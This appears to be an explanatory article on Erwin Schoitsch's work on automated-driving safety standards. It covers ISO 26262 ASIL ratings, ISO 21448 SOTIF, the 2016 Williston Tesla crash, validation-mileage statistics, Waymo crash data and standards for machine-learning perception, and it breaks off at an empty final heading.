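# Erwin Schoitsch on automated driving safety standards: ISO 26262, SOTIF and beyond

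## Who is Erwin Schoitsch, and what do ISO 26262 and SOTIF require?

Erwin Schoitsch is an Austrian dependability engineer who has helped write international safety standards and, since the mid-2010s, has surveyed those that apply to automated driving. His surveys repeatedly discuss ISO 26262, which covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electronics fail, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when the system falls short even though nothing has failed. Engineers call this second field the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF.

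Schoitsch has worked for more than fifty years at the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology and its predecessors, where he spent decades developing safety-related systems for industry and research. He retired in 2010 but has continued to work for AIT as a freelancer in European research projects, mostly on standards. His entry in dblp, an online computer science bibliography, runs from a 1993 paper on distributed systems to the 2025 workshops of SAFECOMP, a yearly computer safety conference whose proceedings he has often co-edited.

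His committee work began in the 1980s with IEC 61508, the functional safety standard for electrical and programmable systems in any industry, and he is now helping to prepare its third edition. At an IEC kick-off meeting in March 2015, he proposed additions on cybersecurity, safety cases and certification at run time (*Proposals for IEC 61508-3 ED 3.0 Updates and Extensions*, 2015). For road vehicles, he works on functional safety, cybersecurity, artificial intelligence and automated driving in the ISO subcommittee on electronics, TC 22/SC 32. He also belongs to the Austrian mirror committees, which choose the experts Austria sends.

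Schoitsch set out his view of the field in three overviews. *Autonomous Vehicles and Automated Driving* (2016), a paper he wrote alone for the IDIMT conference, covers roadmaps, law and hacking as well as safety. A chapter he wrote in 2020 with his AIT colleague Christoph Schmittner, published by Springer in 2021, concentrates on cybersecurity and safety standards for highly automated vehicles. The third overview, *Report on Ethics and Environmental Requirements* (December 2022), is a deliverable for the EU research project AI4CSM, written by Schoitsch and reviewed by Schmittner. Despite its title, it is largely a guide to standards.

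Much of this writing reports news from committees, whose decisions are not Schoitsch's own. He explains that each national committee has one vote, so Luxembourg's counts as much as China's, and that a working group's convenor has to look for consensus. Some drafts have drawn more than 500 pages of comments.

### Levels of driving automation

SAE International, an engineering association, sorts driving automation into six levels, which ISO (2022) adopts in ISO 21448. Level 0 means no automation. At Level 1 the system shares control of steering and speed with the driver, and at Level 2 it controls both, but the driver still watches the road and has to step in when something goes wrong. From Level 3 the system also watches the road, and the user may do something else but must be ready to take over. A Level 4 system does not need a user ready to take over, because it can bring the car to a minimal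 risk condition by itself if it cannot complete a trip. Systems at Levels 1 to 4 work only within an operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which the developer designed the system. A Level 5 system has no such limit. A system at Level 3 or above performs the whole driving task and counts as an automated driving system (ADS).

Level 2 and Level 3 are easy to confuse. In 2016 Schoitsch placed most driver assistance at Level 2 and thought that a few functions, including lane keeping and parking assistance, might have reached Level 3. Under SAE's criterion, a lane-keeping system that requires the driver to watch the road is at Level 1 or 2, however well it steers.

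### ISO 26262: when something fails

ISO adapted IEC 61508 to the electronics of road vehicles, published it as ISO 26262 in 2011, and added a tenth part in 2012. The second edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), has twelve parts and also covers trucks, buses and motorcycles. A third edition is in draft, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN.

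ISO 26262 defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. These malfunctions can be random hardware failures, such as a component wearing out, or systematic failures, such as a programming error that produces the same wrong output whenever the same conditions recur. The standard covers a vehicle's whole life, from development to decommissioning, but decisions made early, in the concept phase, determine how strict the rest of the work must be.

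The US road-safety agency NHTSA has published a worked example for steer-by-wire, based on the 2011 edition of ISO 26262. In steer-by-wire, electronics carry the driver's commands to the wheels, with no mechanical link in normal operation. Engineers first define the "item", the system under study, by drawing its boundary, listing its functions and recording their assumptions. NHTSA's item responds to the driver's commands and also accepts steering requests from other systems, such as automated lane centring.

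Next, in the hazard analysis, the analysts checked each function against seven guidewords that describe ways it could go wrong. For example, one function senses the torque that the driver applies to the steering wheel. Under the guideword "not requested", the sensor reports torque although nobody is steering, and the car may swerve. The analysts used a second method to look for commands that are harmless in one context and dangerous in another. Turning the rear wheels against the front ones, for instance, helps at low speed but can destabilise a fast car. Using both methods, the analysts identified six hazards at the level of the whole vehicle. ISO 26262 prescribes neither method, so two competent teams may arrive at somewhat different lists.

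The analysts then combine each hazard with situations in which it might strike (NHTSA used 14) and give three ratings:

- Severity, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or fatal ones).
- Exposure, from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability), for how likely the vehicle is to be in that situation.
- Controllability, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable), for whether the people involved can still avert the harm. They include the driver, the passengers and anyone near the vehicle.

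From these the analysts read off an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the lowest, to D, the highest. Below A stands QM, for quality management, where none of the four levels applies. For hazards of severity S3 the standard gives these results:

| Exposure | C1: simply controllable | C2: normally controllable | C3: difficult to control or uncontrollable |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1: very low | QM | QM | A |
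| E2: low | QM | A | B |
| E3: medium | A | B | C |
| E4: high | B | C | D |

Throughout the scheme, including the rows for S1 and S2, the level depends on the sum of the three class numbers, provided each is at least 1. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything less gives QM. Moving one step down on any of the three scales therefore lowers the level by one.

Unintended steering shows how much depends on the third rating, controllability. NHTSA considered a car that travels at 100 to 130 km/h on a country road and veers into an oncoming vehicle. People would probably die, so severity is S3. Such driving is common enough for exposure class E4, which covers situations that may take up more than a tenth of driving time. The driver could hardly correct the swerve, so controllability is C3. Together, the three ratings give ASIL D. Ito (2016), in *Development of ECU Hardware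 for EPS Conforming to Functional Safety (ISO26262)*, arrived at the same ratings for the electric power steering of the Japanese supplier JTEKT.

If the unwanted torque is weak and the analysts judge that drivers can normally hold the car in its lane, controllability becomes C2 and the level drops to ASIL C. If they judge the swerve simple to control, controllability becomes C1 and the level drops to ASIL B. The road is the same in all three cases and a head-on collision would be just as deadly, so the two-level difference comes only from the assumption about the driver. After a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, Schoitsch saw a weakness in making the level depend on this assumption.

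The ASIL determines which of the standard's requirements apply. Analysts give each hazard the strictest ASIL they found for it in any situation, then assign that level to a safety goal, a top-level requirement to prevent the hazard. A goal that covers several hazards takes the strictest of their levels. Engineers then work out what the individual parts must do to achieve the goals. NHTSA's study produced 81 such requirements as illustrations, not official rules. Manufacturers can meet such requirements with redundant components, plausibility checks, fault detection or warnings to the driver.

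An ASIL does not include an estimate of how often the part will fail. The Volpe Center, the US transport research centre that carried out NHTSA's study, considers this one of the strengths of ISO 26262 over IEC 61508, whose corresponding level uses component failure rates. Engineers use failure rates later, to test the finished design. Ito describes how JTEKT's engineers calculate a failure rate for each electronic component and the share of failures that the diagnostics would catch. They use these to calculate the hourly probability of violating each safety goal.

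### ISO 21448: when nothing has failed

That procedure covers only departures from what the designers intended. The concept phase of ISO 26262 excludes the nominal performance of the electronics, and engineers who apply the standard assume that the intended function is itself safe. This is reasonable for airbags or stability control, because the industry has long-trusted ways of designing and testing them, and ISO 21448 is not meant for such systems. It is a poor assumption for vehicles that have to interpret their surroundings, because they can misread the road even when every component is working correctly.

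ISO defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies, which it divides into two kinds. The specification may have a gap, for example if it omits an uncommon road sign that the system then cannot process. Or the technology may have a limit, such as the range of a sensor or the speed of a processor. ISO acknowledges that either could be called a systematic fault, since both result from how the system was designed, but it treats them separately because they need different remedies from those in ISO 26262.

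An insufficiency can have no effect for years until a triggering condition, a particular circumstance of a driving scenario, turns it into hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The insufficiency is the system's weak recognition, and the triggering condition is whatever made this sign look like a vehicle. Whether anyone is harmed depends on the rest of the scene, such as a car close behind, and on whether somebody regains control in time.

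The analysis covers both direct and indirect foreseeable misuse. In direct misuse, the driver helps to cause the hazardous behaviour, for example by switching on a motorway function in town, where it fails to react to a stop sign. ISO treats this as a possible triggering condition. A driver who falls asleep while a Level 2 system steers is an example of indirect misuse, because the driver doesn't cause the hazardous behaviour but can't correct the system's mistakes. In another ISO example, a camera monitors the driver's attention. For harm to occur, the driver must be inattentive, one condition must defeat the camera, and another must lead the car onto a wrong path. The developer therefore has to look for insufficiencies in the monitoring as well as in the driving. Deliberate abuse and cyberattacks are outside the standard.

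ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developer knows of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. For known scenarios that are not hazardous, the developer only needs to confirm this by testing. For known hazardous scenarios, the developer can improve the system, restrict its use, hand control to the driver or make misuse harder, and then test again. Unknown hazardous scenarios are harder to deal with, because nobody can write a test for a situation that nobody has thought of. Developers search for them with long road trials and simulation, and can then treat any they find as known scenarios. The fourth area contains unknown scenarios that are not hazardous. The aim is to shrink both hazardous areas until the remaining risk is acceptable.

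SOTIF does not use an ASIL to define what "acceptable" means. The developer sets an acceptance criterion, such as a rate of accidents per kilometre derived from traffic statistics, and a validation target to show that the criterion is met, such as an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour. ISO's examples use the letters X and Y in place of figures, so developers have to supply the numbers and defend them. This leaves considerably more to their judgement than the ASIL table does, although the three ratings behind an ASIL are also judgements.

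The 2022 standard replaced a 2019 Publicly Available Specification (PAS), a type of document that ISO can use for subjects not yet ready for a full standard. ISO extended the scope to all levels of driving automation, reworked the definitions to clarify how hazards arise, and added a clause on the operation phase, after customers have begun to use the function. This clause addresses unknown scenarios, some of which will appear only in ordinary traffic. Schoitsch and Schmittner had only the PAS to work from in 2020. The full standard was out by the time of the AI4CSM report, and its revision began in October 2025, according to DIN.

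### One camera under both standards

Suppose a car relies on a front camera to detect pedestrians, and the camera's image sensor breaks and delivers a frozen picture. This malfunction falls under ISO 26262. The engineers will have rated the hazard of not braking for a pedestrian, assigned an ASIL and built in a check that detects when the picture stops changing. A second camera of the same type could take over.

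On another day the same camera works as specified, but the sun is low behind a pedestrian and the system fails to recognise the person in the glare. The self-test finds no fault because the camera has none. The low sun is the triggering condition and the system's limited ability to cope with glare is the functional insufficiency, so the case falls under ISO 21448. The second camera would help little, since it faces the same sun and is likely to miss the same pedestrian. Radar might help, as might driving more slowly in strong glare, or switching the function off in such light after giving the driver time to take over. But first someone has to discover that low sun is a problem, and at what angles and for which pedestrians. That is harder when a trained model does the recognition, because nobody has written down its rules. ISO notes that failures of perception and robustness matter particularly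 where a function uses machine learning, which it has since covered in a separate document, ISO/PAS 8800.

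## Why does he think ISO 26262 is not enough for automated driving?

Schoitsch's 2016 argument starts from a crash near Williston, Florida, on 7 May that year. A Tesla Model S was travelling along a highway with Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, controlling its steering and speed when an oncoming truck turned left across its path. The car went under the trailer at 74 mph (119 km/h) without braking, and its driver died.

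### An inattentive driver and an unseen trailer

A favourable controllability rating assumes that the driver will catch a failure, and Schoitsch questioned that assumption. A driver who has seen Autopilot work for a long time may come to rely on it too much. Because this misuse is foreseeable, he concluded that even the requirements for high ASILs "may not be sufficient" where they still depend on the driver. He expected the transition from conventional to autonomous driving to be the most critical phase, because drivers would be less alert while they were still needed.

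Engineers rely heavily on this assumption. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe how BMW developed its first Level 3 system, and they use lane keeping to explain how lower levels differ. A violent swerve calls for ASIL D, as in the steer-by-wire example, so the engineers limit the steering force and develop the limiter to ASIL D. Moderate drift is still possible, but the driver will probably correct it, so it usually falls outside ISO 26262. From Level 3 upwards this division no longer works, because the driver is only a limited fallback. Schoitsch argues that it can already fail at Level 2.

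The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) was still investigating the crash when Schoitsch wrote. Its findings on the driver, in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), support his view. Autopilot was on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and the car detected hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds of that time. It displayed seven visual warnings and followed six of them with a chime, but the driver could restart the warning sequence each time by touching the wheel. The driver may have had up to 10.4 seconds to see the truck and react.

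The NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". Schoitsch had written that the driver neglected his duty and that manufacturers made claims beyond what they had tested. The NTSB also criticized a specific part of the design: Tesla's manual reserved automatic steering for highways with entry and exit ramps, but the car let the driver switch it on elsewhere, including on this road. After the crash, Tesla shortened the time before the first warning on faster roads and made the system lock out drivers who ignored repeated alerts, but drivers could still use it on any road with adequate lane markings.

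A stricter ASIL would probably not have saved the driver. Schoitsch noted that the vision system seemed unable, under certain conditions, to identify a vehicle crossing from the side. The NTSB went further and concluded that the car's automation "was not designed to" identify the truck. NHTSA found no defect, and none of the companies it asked had designed their emergency braking, up to the 2016 model year, to brake for crossing traffic.

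Nothing had malfunctioned, either. If Tesla's engineers had assumed an inattentive driver, chosen C3 and developed the braking function to ASIL D, the electronics would have been more reliable but still would not have braked for a trailer crossing from the side. The crash combines a functional insufficiency with indirect misuse, which ISO 21448 covers, but that standard did not yet exist. Schoitsch's argument holds for a different accident, in which the steering or a sensor breaks while the driver is looking elsewhere, because the engineers would then have chosen too low an ASIL.

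### From the driver's command to a perceived road

By 2020 Schoitsch and Schmittner were making a broader argument. The main task of a car's electronics used to be to detect the driver's command and pass it on without distorting it. ISO 26262 addresses failures in that task. Newer systems adjust the command or make decisions of their own, and they act on a picture of the road computed from sensor data. Developers therefore need some assurance that the picture matches the road. They also cannot know every dangerous situation beforehand, which is why ISO 21448 considers unknown scenarios.

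The two authors give the example of Volvo, whose self-driving cars had trouble detecting kangaroos, which hop, unlike the large animals native to Sweden. Even a complete list of component failures would not include this hazard.

Kangaroos are a fairly mild example of the unknown, though, because Australian drivers already knew about them and could have warned Volvo. Schoitsch and Schmittner conclude that engineers must learn about the places where people will use the car, but this does not help with a situation that nobody has thought of. The Williston trailer exposed a weakness that manufacturers already knew about, since they knew what they had designed their brakes to do. The remedy for a known weakness like that is to restrict the system's use, and the NTSB recommended that cars themselves limit automation to the conditions for which it was designed.

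Werling and colleagues add a technical reason why ISO 26262 fits perception badly. The standard is based on the principle that engineers resolve every error they identify, which works for programming mistakes. But a perception system might be required to detect every pedestrian within 50 metres and measure the distance to within one metre. No current system does this every time, so engineers who test one intensively will always find errors. They can make these errors rarer but not eliminate them, and except for random hardware failures, the standard has no good way of handling a component that keeps failing at a low rate.

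### How many kilometres would be enough?

One way to measure such a rate is to drive a known distance and count occurrences. In 2016 Schoitsch reported that, according to "serious calculations", it would take about 100 million km of driving to establish statistically relevant trust that a fully automated vehicle is no less safe than a human driver. He did not show the calculation, but it is easy to check.

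Suppose deaths happen independently, at a rate of *r* per kilometre. The chance of driving *n* kilometres without a death is then e^(−*rn*). A developer whose cars do this can claim, with confidence 1 − e^(−*rn*), that their true rate is below *r*. The US rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or about 0.68 per 100 million km. Over 100 million km, *rn* is therefore 0.68 and the confidence is 49%. Cars exactly as deadly as the American average would pass this test about half the time. For 95% confidence, *rn* has to reach 3.0, which requires about 442 million km (275 million miles) without a death. The distance would be longer in a country with a lower death rate.

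The figure of 100 million km may come from a calculation at 50% confidence, which gives 102 million km. Kalra and Paddock mention in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, that the car industry sometimes accepts this level for components, but it is a weak standard for a claim about deaths. It is a guess that Schoitsch's source calculated the figure this way.

He also wrote that the Williston death came after about 100 million km of Autopilot use, which was no worse than the statistical average. One death in that distance is about one and a half times the US rate, but a single death is too few to show a difference in either direction. Human drivers were also supposed to be supervising the system throughout.

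Kalra and Paddock arrive at the same 275 million miles and point out that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover them. Even this assumes that nobody dies. A single death along the way raises the distance to about 435 million miles. Their other questions allow for failures and need far more driving:

| Miles needed to show | Deaths (human rate 1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
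|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

All three rows use 95% confidence, and the last also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The distances differ so much because precision depends on the number of events observed. Researchers have to observe about 96 deaths to know a death rate to within 20%. Smaller improvements take more driving to prove, and showing a 5% reduction in deaths would take 215 billion miles.

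A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, asked why the calculation used only 100 cars, since 100,000 cars driving for an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but a fleet of that size would normally already be in public use, and Kalra and Paddock wanted to know what a developer can prove before then. A better objection in the same discussion was that developers take precautions that give some confidence in a self-driving car before its first mile, so it matters how much the driving adds to that confidence. Earlier evidence can shorten the road test if it is good.

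### What driverless cars had shown by mid-2026

Fleets have since become large enough to answer part of the question. Waymo, the largest robotaxi company in the US, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, just short of RAND's 275 million. In an analysis of five metropolitan areas, Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had (841 fewer), and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse.

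These comparisons are the company's own, but an outside study, *Rise of the machines*, reached a similar conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) announced the results in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Researchers read the crash narratives and counted the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to Carrier Management (2026), they found 64 in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places.

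Waymo's advantage varied by city. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but a slightly higher rate than for human drivers in Austin, where the sample was small. Injury crashes were 81% lower overall. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the comparison is limited because Waymo did not run driverless cars on freeways during the study period, while 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen on interstates and freeways, and because robotaxis often travel empty, so fewer people can be hurt. The comparison also puts Waymo at a disadvantage because the researchers counted all its reportable crashes but only the human crashes that were actually reported.

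This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars do better than human drivers on ordinary crashes and injuries, mostly on city streets. It does not settle whether they also do better on deaths. At the 2013 US rate, we would expect about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record of zero would fall just short of showing a lower rate with 95% confidence. The US rate also covers freeways, country roads and motorcycles, so it is a poor comparison for a robotaxi in town.

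The results for severe crashes do not give a death rate either, because Waymo (2026) counts serious and fatal injuries together. In the data to March 2026, Waymo put the reduction in these crashes at 94%, or 47 crashes, which implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 50.

The IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo, because no other company's mileage was available, so the results do not necessarily apply to other systems. They also come too late to decide whether a car is ready for the road. Waymo treats them as validation after deployment and bases its decision to deploy on a separate safety case.

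### Simulation, test track and road

Schoitsch concluded in 2016 that developers would need simulation in addition to road tests. In 2020 he and Schmittner compared three kinds of testing. Simulation is safe and cheap, but it covers only predefined scenarios. A test track is also safe, but nothing unexpected happens there. Unexpected situations do occur on public roads, but testing there is expensive and puts other people at risk. They admitted that finding a sufficient combination still needed research.

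Engineers can simulate a trailer crossing the road thousands of times, varying its height, colour and angle. On a track, they can drive towards a dummy trailer to check that the simulated camera and radar behave like the real ones. Road driving then shows how often trucks turn across traffic, and may reveal a kind of trailer that nobody had simulated. But no fixed number of simulated kilometres can replace a real one, so somebody has to argue that the three sets of results together are enough.

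For that argument Schoitsch and Schmittner pointed to UL 4600, a 2020 standard for evaluating autonomous products. It centres on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its stated use. They stressed that it addresses edge cases, the rare situations at the limits of what a system can handle. A safety case cannot make up for missing tests, but developers writing one have to state what each test is meant to prove. A reviewer can then see where a claim rests on a simulation that nobody has checked against reality.

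Later work has supplied some of the missing methods. ISO published a framework for scenario-based safety evaluation, ISO 34502, in 2022, and researchers have sped up simulation by concentrating on the rare dangerous moments. But *A Survey on an Emerging Safety Challenge for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2024) still lists verification and validation among the challenges ahead.

BMW's framework goes further towards an answer by measuring the components and calculating the risk for the whole car from the results. Werling and colleagues call the attempt to prove a finished car safe by road testing alone the "Approval Trap". In a simplified example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors, a camera, a lidar (a laser scanner) and a radar, detect one. In 1,000 encounters the sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians respectively. From these results,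 Werling and colleagues estimate that the car would fail to react about 1.1 times in 100,000. Testing only the whole car would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate, a hundred times as many encounters.

The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. If heavy spray, for example, blinded two of them at once in one encounter in a thousand, the car would fail about 90 times as often as estimated. Independence is only a first assumption, and the full method also examines failures that occur together, then runs simulations with randomly varied conditions to estimate the remaining risk.

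This framework supported the regulatory approval of BMW's Level 3 system, so the combination was sufficient for one product. But that system drives only in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 km/h. The authors also say that existing standards alone still do not provide the means to validate systems at Level 3 and above. ISO 21448 suggests that developers translate the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into requirements for its components, but it is vague about how.

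## What does machine-learning perception change?

A deep neural network passes an image through many layers of simple calculations. During training, a computer adjusts the numbers in these calculations, called weights, until the outputs match a large set of labelled examples. In his 2022 report for AI4CSM, Schoitsch wrote that engineers could not "at the moment" assess AI components, particularly deep neural networks, using methods that the functional-safety community accepts. He concluded that engineers needed guidance on which kinds of AI they may use in safety-critical systems, and under what circumstances.

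KAN, a German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work, shared his view. Its *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* states that IEC 61508 contained no usable information on AI and that the revision then under way would not add any.

Schoitsch does not seem to have revisited the statement. His publications listed in dblp for 2023 and 2024 are about AI tools for industry, and he had already turned to broader subjects in his IDIMT papers, such as risk and ethics in *Towards a Resilient Society* (2020). In a 2024 ERCIM News article, *Engineering Secure, Trustworthy, and Ethically Sound AI-Based Computer Systems*, Ghafourian, Tauber and four colleagues, with Schoitsch as last author, propose a checklist and a self-assessment tool for companies that bring AI into their factories. They mention that algorithmic decisions are typically opaque and may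 go wrong if the environment changes, but they are concerned with employees rather than road users.

### Why the usual methods do not fit

Schoitsch's report gives the conclusion but not the reasons, which other researchers had worked out in the preceding years. Under ISO 26262, software developers write code to meet requirements, review the code and test each requirement. Suppose the wipers have to start when a rain sensor's reading exceeds a certain value. A reviewer can find the line of code that does this, and a tester can try readings above and below that value.

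A development team can specify how well a network should recognise pedestrians, for example that it should detect people up to 100 metres away and miss no more than a given share of them. But the team can't specify which patterns of pixels make up a person, who may be pushing a bicycle or standing half hidden behind a van. The training images have to take the place of that specification. If they include few children running into the road, the network may learn that case badly, and no written requirement will reveal the omission.

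Code review doesn't help much with a neural network that detects pedestrians. A reviewer can inspect the program that multiplies the weights, but what the network has learned about pedestrians is in the weights themselves, and nobody can read a rule from millions of numbers.

Test coverage has a similar problem. Developers measure how much of a program their tests have run, because an untested branch may contain an error. But a typical image-recognition network performs the same operations on every image, so testing it on one picture of an empty road can bring coverage close to 100% without checking whether it recognizes pedestrians.

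Good results on one set of images do not guarantee good results on another. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, distinguish a lack of generalisation, where a system reacts unpredictably to something new, from a lack of robustness, where it treats similar inputs differently. For example, a network may fail to generalise to a person in a carnival costume if its training images included none. It lacks robustness if it detects a pedestrian in one picture but misses the same person in a slightly noisier copy. Even a different camera lens or mounting height can reduce its performance. Retraining may improve the average result but make the network miss people it used to detect.

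ISO 26262 still applies to the chip that runs the network and to ordinary programming errors in the code around it, but its methods do not cover the function the network has learned.

### Technology classes and usage levels

The guidance that Schoitsch presented was a draft of the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469. The AI committee of ISO and IEC was preparing it with the team that maintains the software part of IEC 61508. The draft sorted AI technology into three classes:

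- Class I: engineers can develop and review it with existing functional-safety standards.
- Class II: those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify other methods that establish the required properties, such as additional verification and validation.
- Class III: the standards are not enough, and engineers cannot identify such methods either.

The draft also sorted AI by what engineers use it for:

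| Level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-relevant system, with automated decisions possible | A network detects a pedestrian and triggers braking |
| A2 | Part of a safety-relevant system, without automated decisions | A network provides uncritical diagnostics for the brakes |
| B1 | Offline tool for developing a safety-relevant function that can make automated decisions | A tool generates part of the braking software |
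| B2 | Offline tool for developing a safety-relevant function that makes no automated decisions | A tool generates diagnostic software |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with a possible indirect effect | A route planner prefers busy streets, so emergency braking has to act more often |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect because of separation and control of its behaviour | A music recommender has no access to the driving system |

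A neural pedestrian detector that triggers braking is therefore at level A1. If Schoitsch's statement is right, it is not in class I. To place it in class II, the developers have to list the properties it needs and name a method for establishing each one. They could estimate the share of pedestrians it misses by testing it on images not used in training, and check robustness by adding blur and noise. If they find no way to establish its performance in heavy snow, it belongs in class III for that use, and they would have to exclude heavy snow from the ODD or rely on another sensor.

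The class therefore depends on the available methods as well as the network. If researchers develop a better test, the same detector could move from class III to class II without any change to its weights. This is sensible but leaves room for dispute, because naming a method is easier than showing that it works.

At level D the task is much easier. If the same network only sorts dashcam clips for the driver to watch later, it could miss every pedestrian without affecting the brakes. The developers only need to show that it cannot send commands to the driving system or take up computing time that the brakes need, and they can do this with conventional methods.

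When Schoitsch described the scheme in December 2022, he offered it only as information for research, because ISO/IEC's report, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), had not yet been published. It came out in January 2024. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2025) were not satisfied with it and titled their investigation of the report *No safe AI standardization in sight at present*.

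The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, can contain requirements, unlike the technical report it succeeds. The requirements belong in Part 1, a project registered in May 2024. Part 2 gives guidance and Part 3 gives examples. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. According to the British standards body BSI, the series also covers conventional safety functions that guard a system using AI. Using such a function can be easier than proving the network itself safe, provided the function can detect the danger.

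### From SOTIF to a standard for AI in vehicles

In 2022 Schoitsch reported that the automotive committees were partly applying SOTIF principles to AI and other technologies that engineers cannot assess in the traditional way. The approach suits neural networks because it does not require components to be error-free. When a detector misses pedestrians in low sun, engineers can add a radar or restrict the function, but they can also add suitable images to the training data and retrain the network. They then have to repeat earlier tests, since any of the weights may have changed.

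ISO 21448 has limited guidance on how to do this. Simkin's overview of AI and safety standards, *AI and Functional Safety* (2023), lists one annex of ISO 21448, D.2, on the implications for machine learning. Patel and colleagues reviewed 51 papers on SOTIF published from 2018 to 2023 and still recommend research on how uncertainty in machine-learning perception affects the analysis.

ISO/PAS 8800 provides more. It began as a topic in the preparations for the third edition of ISO 26262 and then received its own working group. The first meeting took place on 7 December 2021, the same day as Schoitsch's talk *AI in Automotive Standardization* (2021) to Austria's mirror committee on AI. He lists nine sub-teams, which covered:

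- concepts and definitions
- scope
- functional safety and SOTIF
- the safety life cycle
- safety-related properties of AI
- the choice of AI techniques
- data
- verification, validation and safety analysis
- measures during operation

Partners in the AI4CSM project contributed to the last seven. The result, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), largely follows this plan. It also has chapters on assurance arguments and confidence in software tools, topics that don't appear in the sub-teams' names.

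Schoitsch said that PAS 8800 would cover AI in road vehicles generally, while Annex B of TS 5083 would deal with issues specific to automated driving systems. The two are more closely connected in the published version. ISO describes the annex as an application of PAS 8800 to automated driving systems, so developers of a robotaxi's perception would use both. TS 5083, titled *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, was published in April 2025, and its revision began that December, according to DIN.

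PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis for the whole vehicle, so work on the pedestrian detector starts from a requirement that the vehicle's engineers have already derived. The developers translate this into requirements for the AI system, using safety-related properties such as robustness, and then specify the data. For example, a requirement for detection in low sun should lead to a requirement for images with the sun at different angles. Developers should be able to trace such links in both directions, so that when the network misses a pedestrian in glare, they can check whether the training images were the cause.

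Verification covers the network, the processing before and after it, and the complete AI system. Once customers are driving the cars, the manufacturer collects field data and periodically re-evaluates the safety argument. If it retrains the network, it has to validate and approve the new version before release.

In 2020 Schoitsch and Schmittner had already cited tools that could help with parts of this work, including WildDash, a set of test images for programs that label each part of a road scene. To build it, researchers at AIT and their colleagues began with a risk analysis of what can go wrong in camera images, such as blur, overexposure or a dirty windscreen. They marked the hazards present in each image and compared a program's results with and without each one. When they presented the benchmark in 2018, they tried it on three baseline algorithms and found that the separate scores described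 robustness better than a single average. Separate scores are useful for a SOTIF analysis because a low score for one hazard points to a possible triggering condition. But a good score covers only the hazards that the researchers thought of and found images for.

The other tool, from the European research project AutoDrive, is a set of monitors that detect signs of weakness in a running system so that it can react before it fails. For a neural network, a monitor could use the uncertainty of the output. Some uncertainty comes from the image itself, for example when glare hides a pedestrian, and more training data will not remove it. The rest comes from gaps in what the network has learned, which more data can reduce. In both cases the car could slow down. But a network can also be wrong with high confidence, so a monitor that relies only on that confidence will miss some errors. Comparing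 the network's output with radar data might catch them.

### Can a part without an ASIL be dangerous?

Developers also have to decide which AI components need this treatment. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), Abbaspour, Mahadevan and two colleagues at Qualcomm argue that a component rated QM, which has no ASIL, can still be dangerous, though some engineers conclude from the rating that it cannot. They constructed a case about a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways.

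In the engineers' example, a car is on an ordinary road close to a motorway. The perception system wrongly places it on the motorway and offers hands-off driving, which the driver accepts. The system then computes a wrong path, and the car leaves its lane and hits something. Under ISO 26262, the engineers rate this S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability, which add up to six and give a rating of QM (quality management). They also note that the driver is responsible for switching the function on only where it is allowed.

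Under ISO 21448, however, the developer has to assess the remaining risk even though the part is QM, because severity and controllability are both above zero. Abbaspour and colleagues assume for the example that this risk is too high, so their case shows that a QM component can contribute to a serious accident, but not how often one does. The case also does not reveal a gap between the two standards, because ISO 21448 already requires the assessment and the mistake is to skip it when a part has no ASIL.

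The QM rating is also fragile. If the analysts judged exposure or controllability one class worse, the sum would be seven and the component would need ASIL A. The rating also depends partly on a driver whom the system has just encouraged to let go of the wheel, which resembles the problem Schoitsch raised after the Williston crash.

### A good process and an unknown error rate

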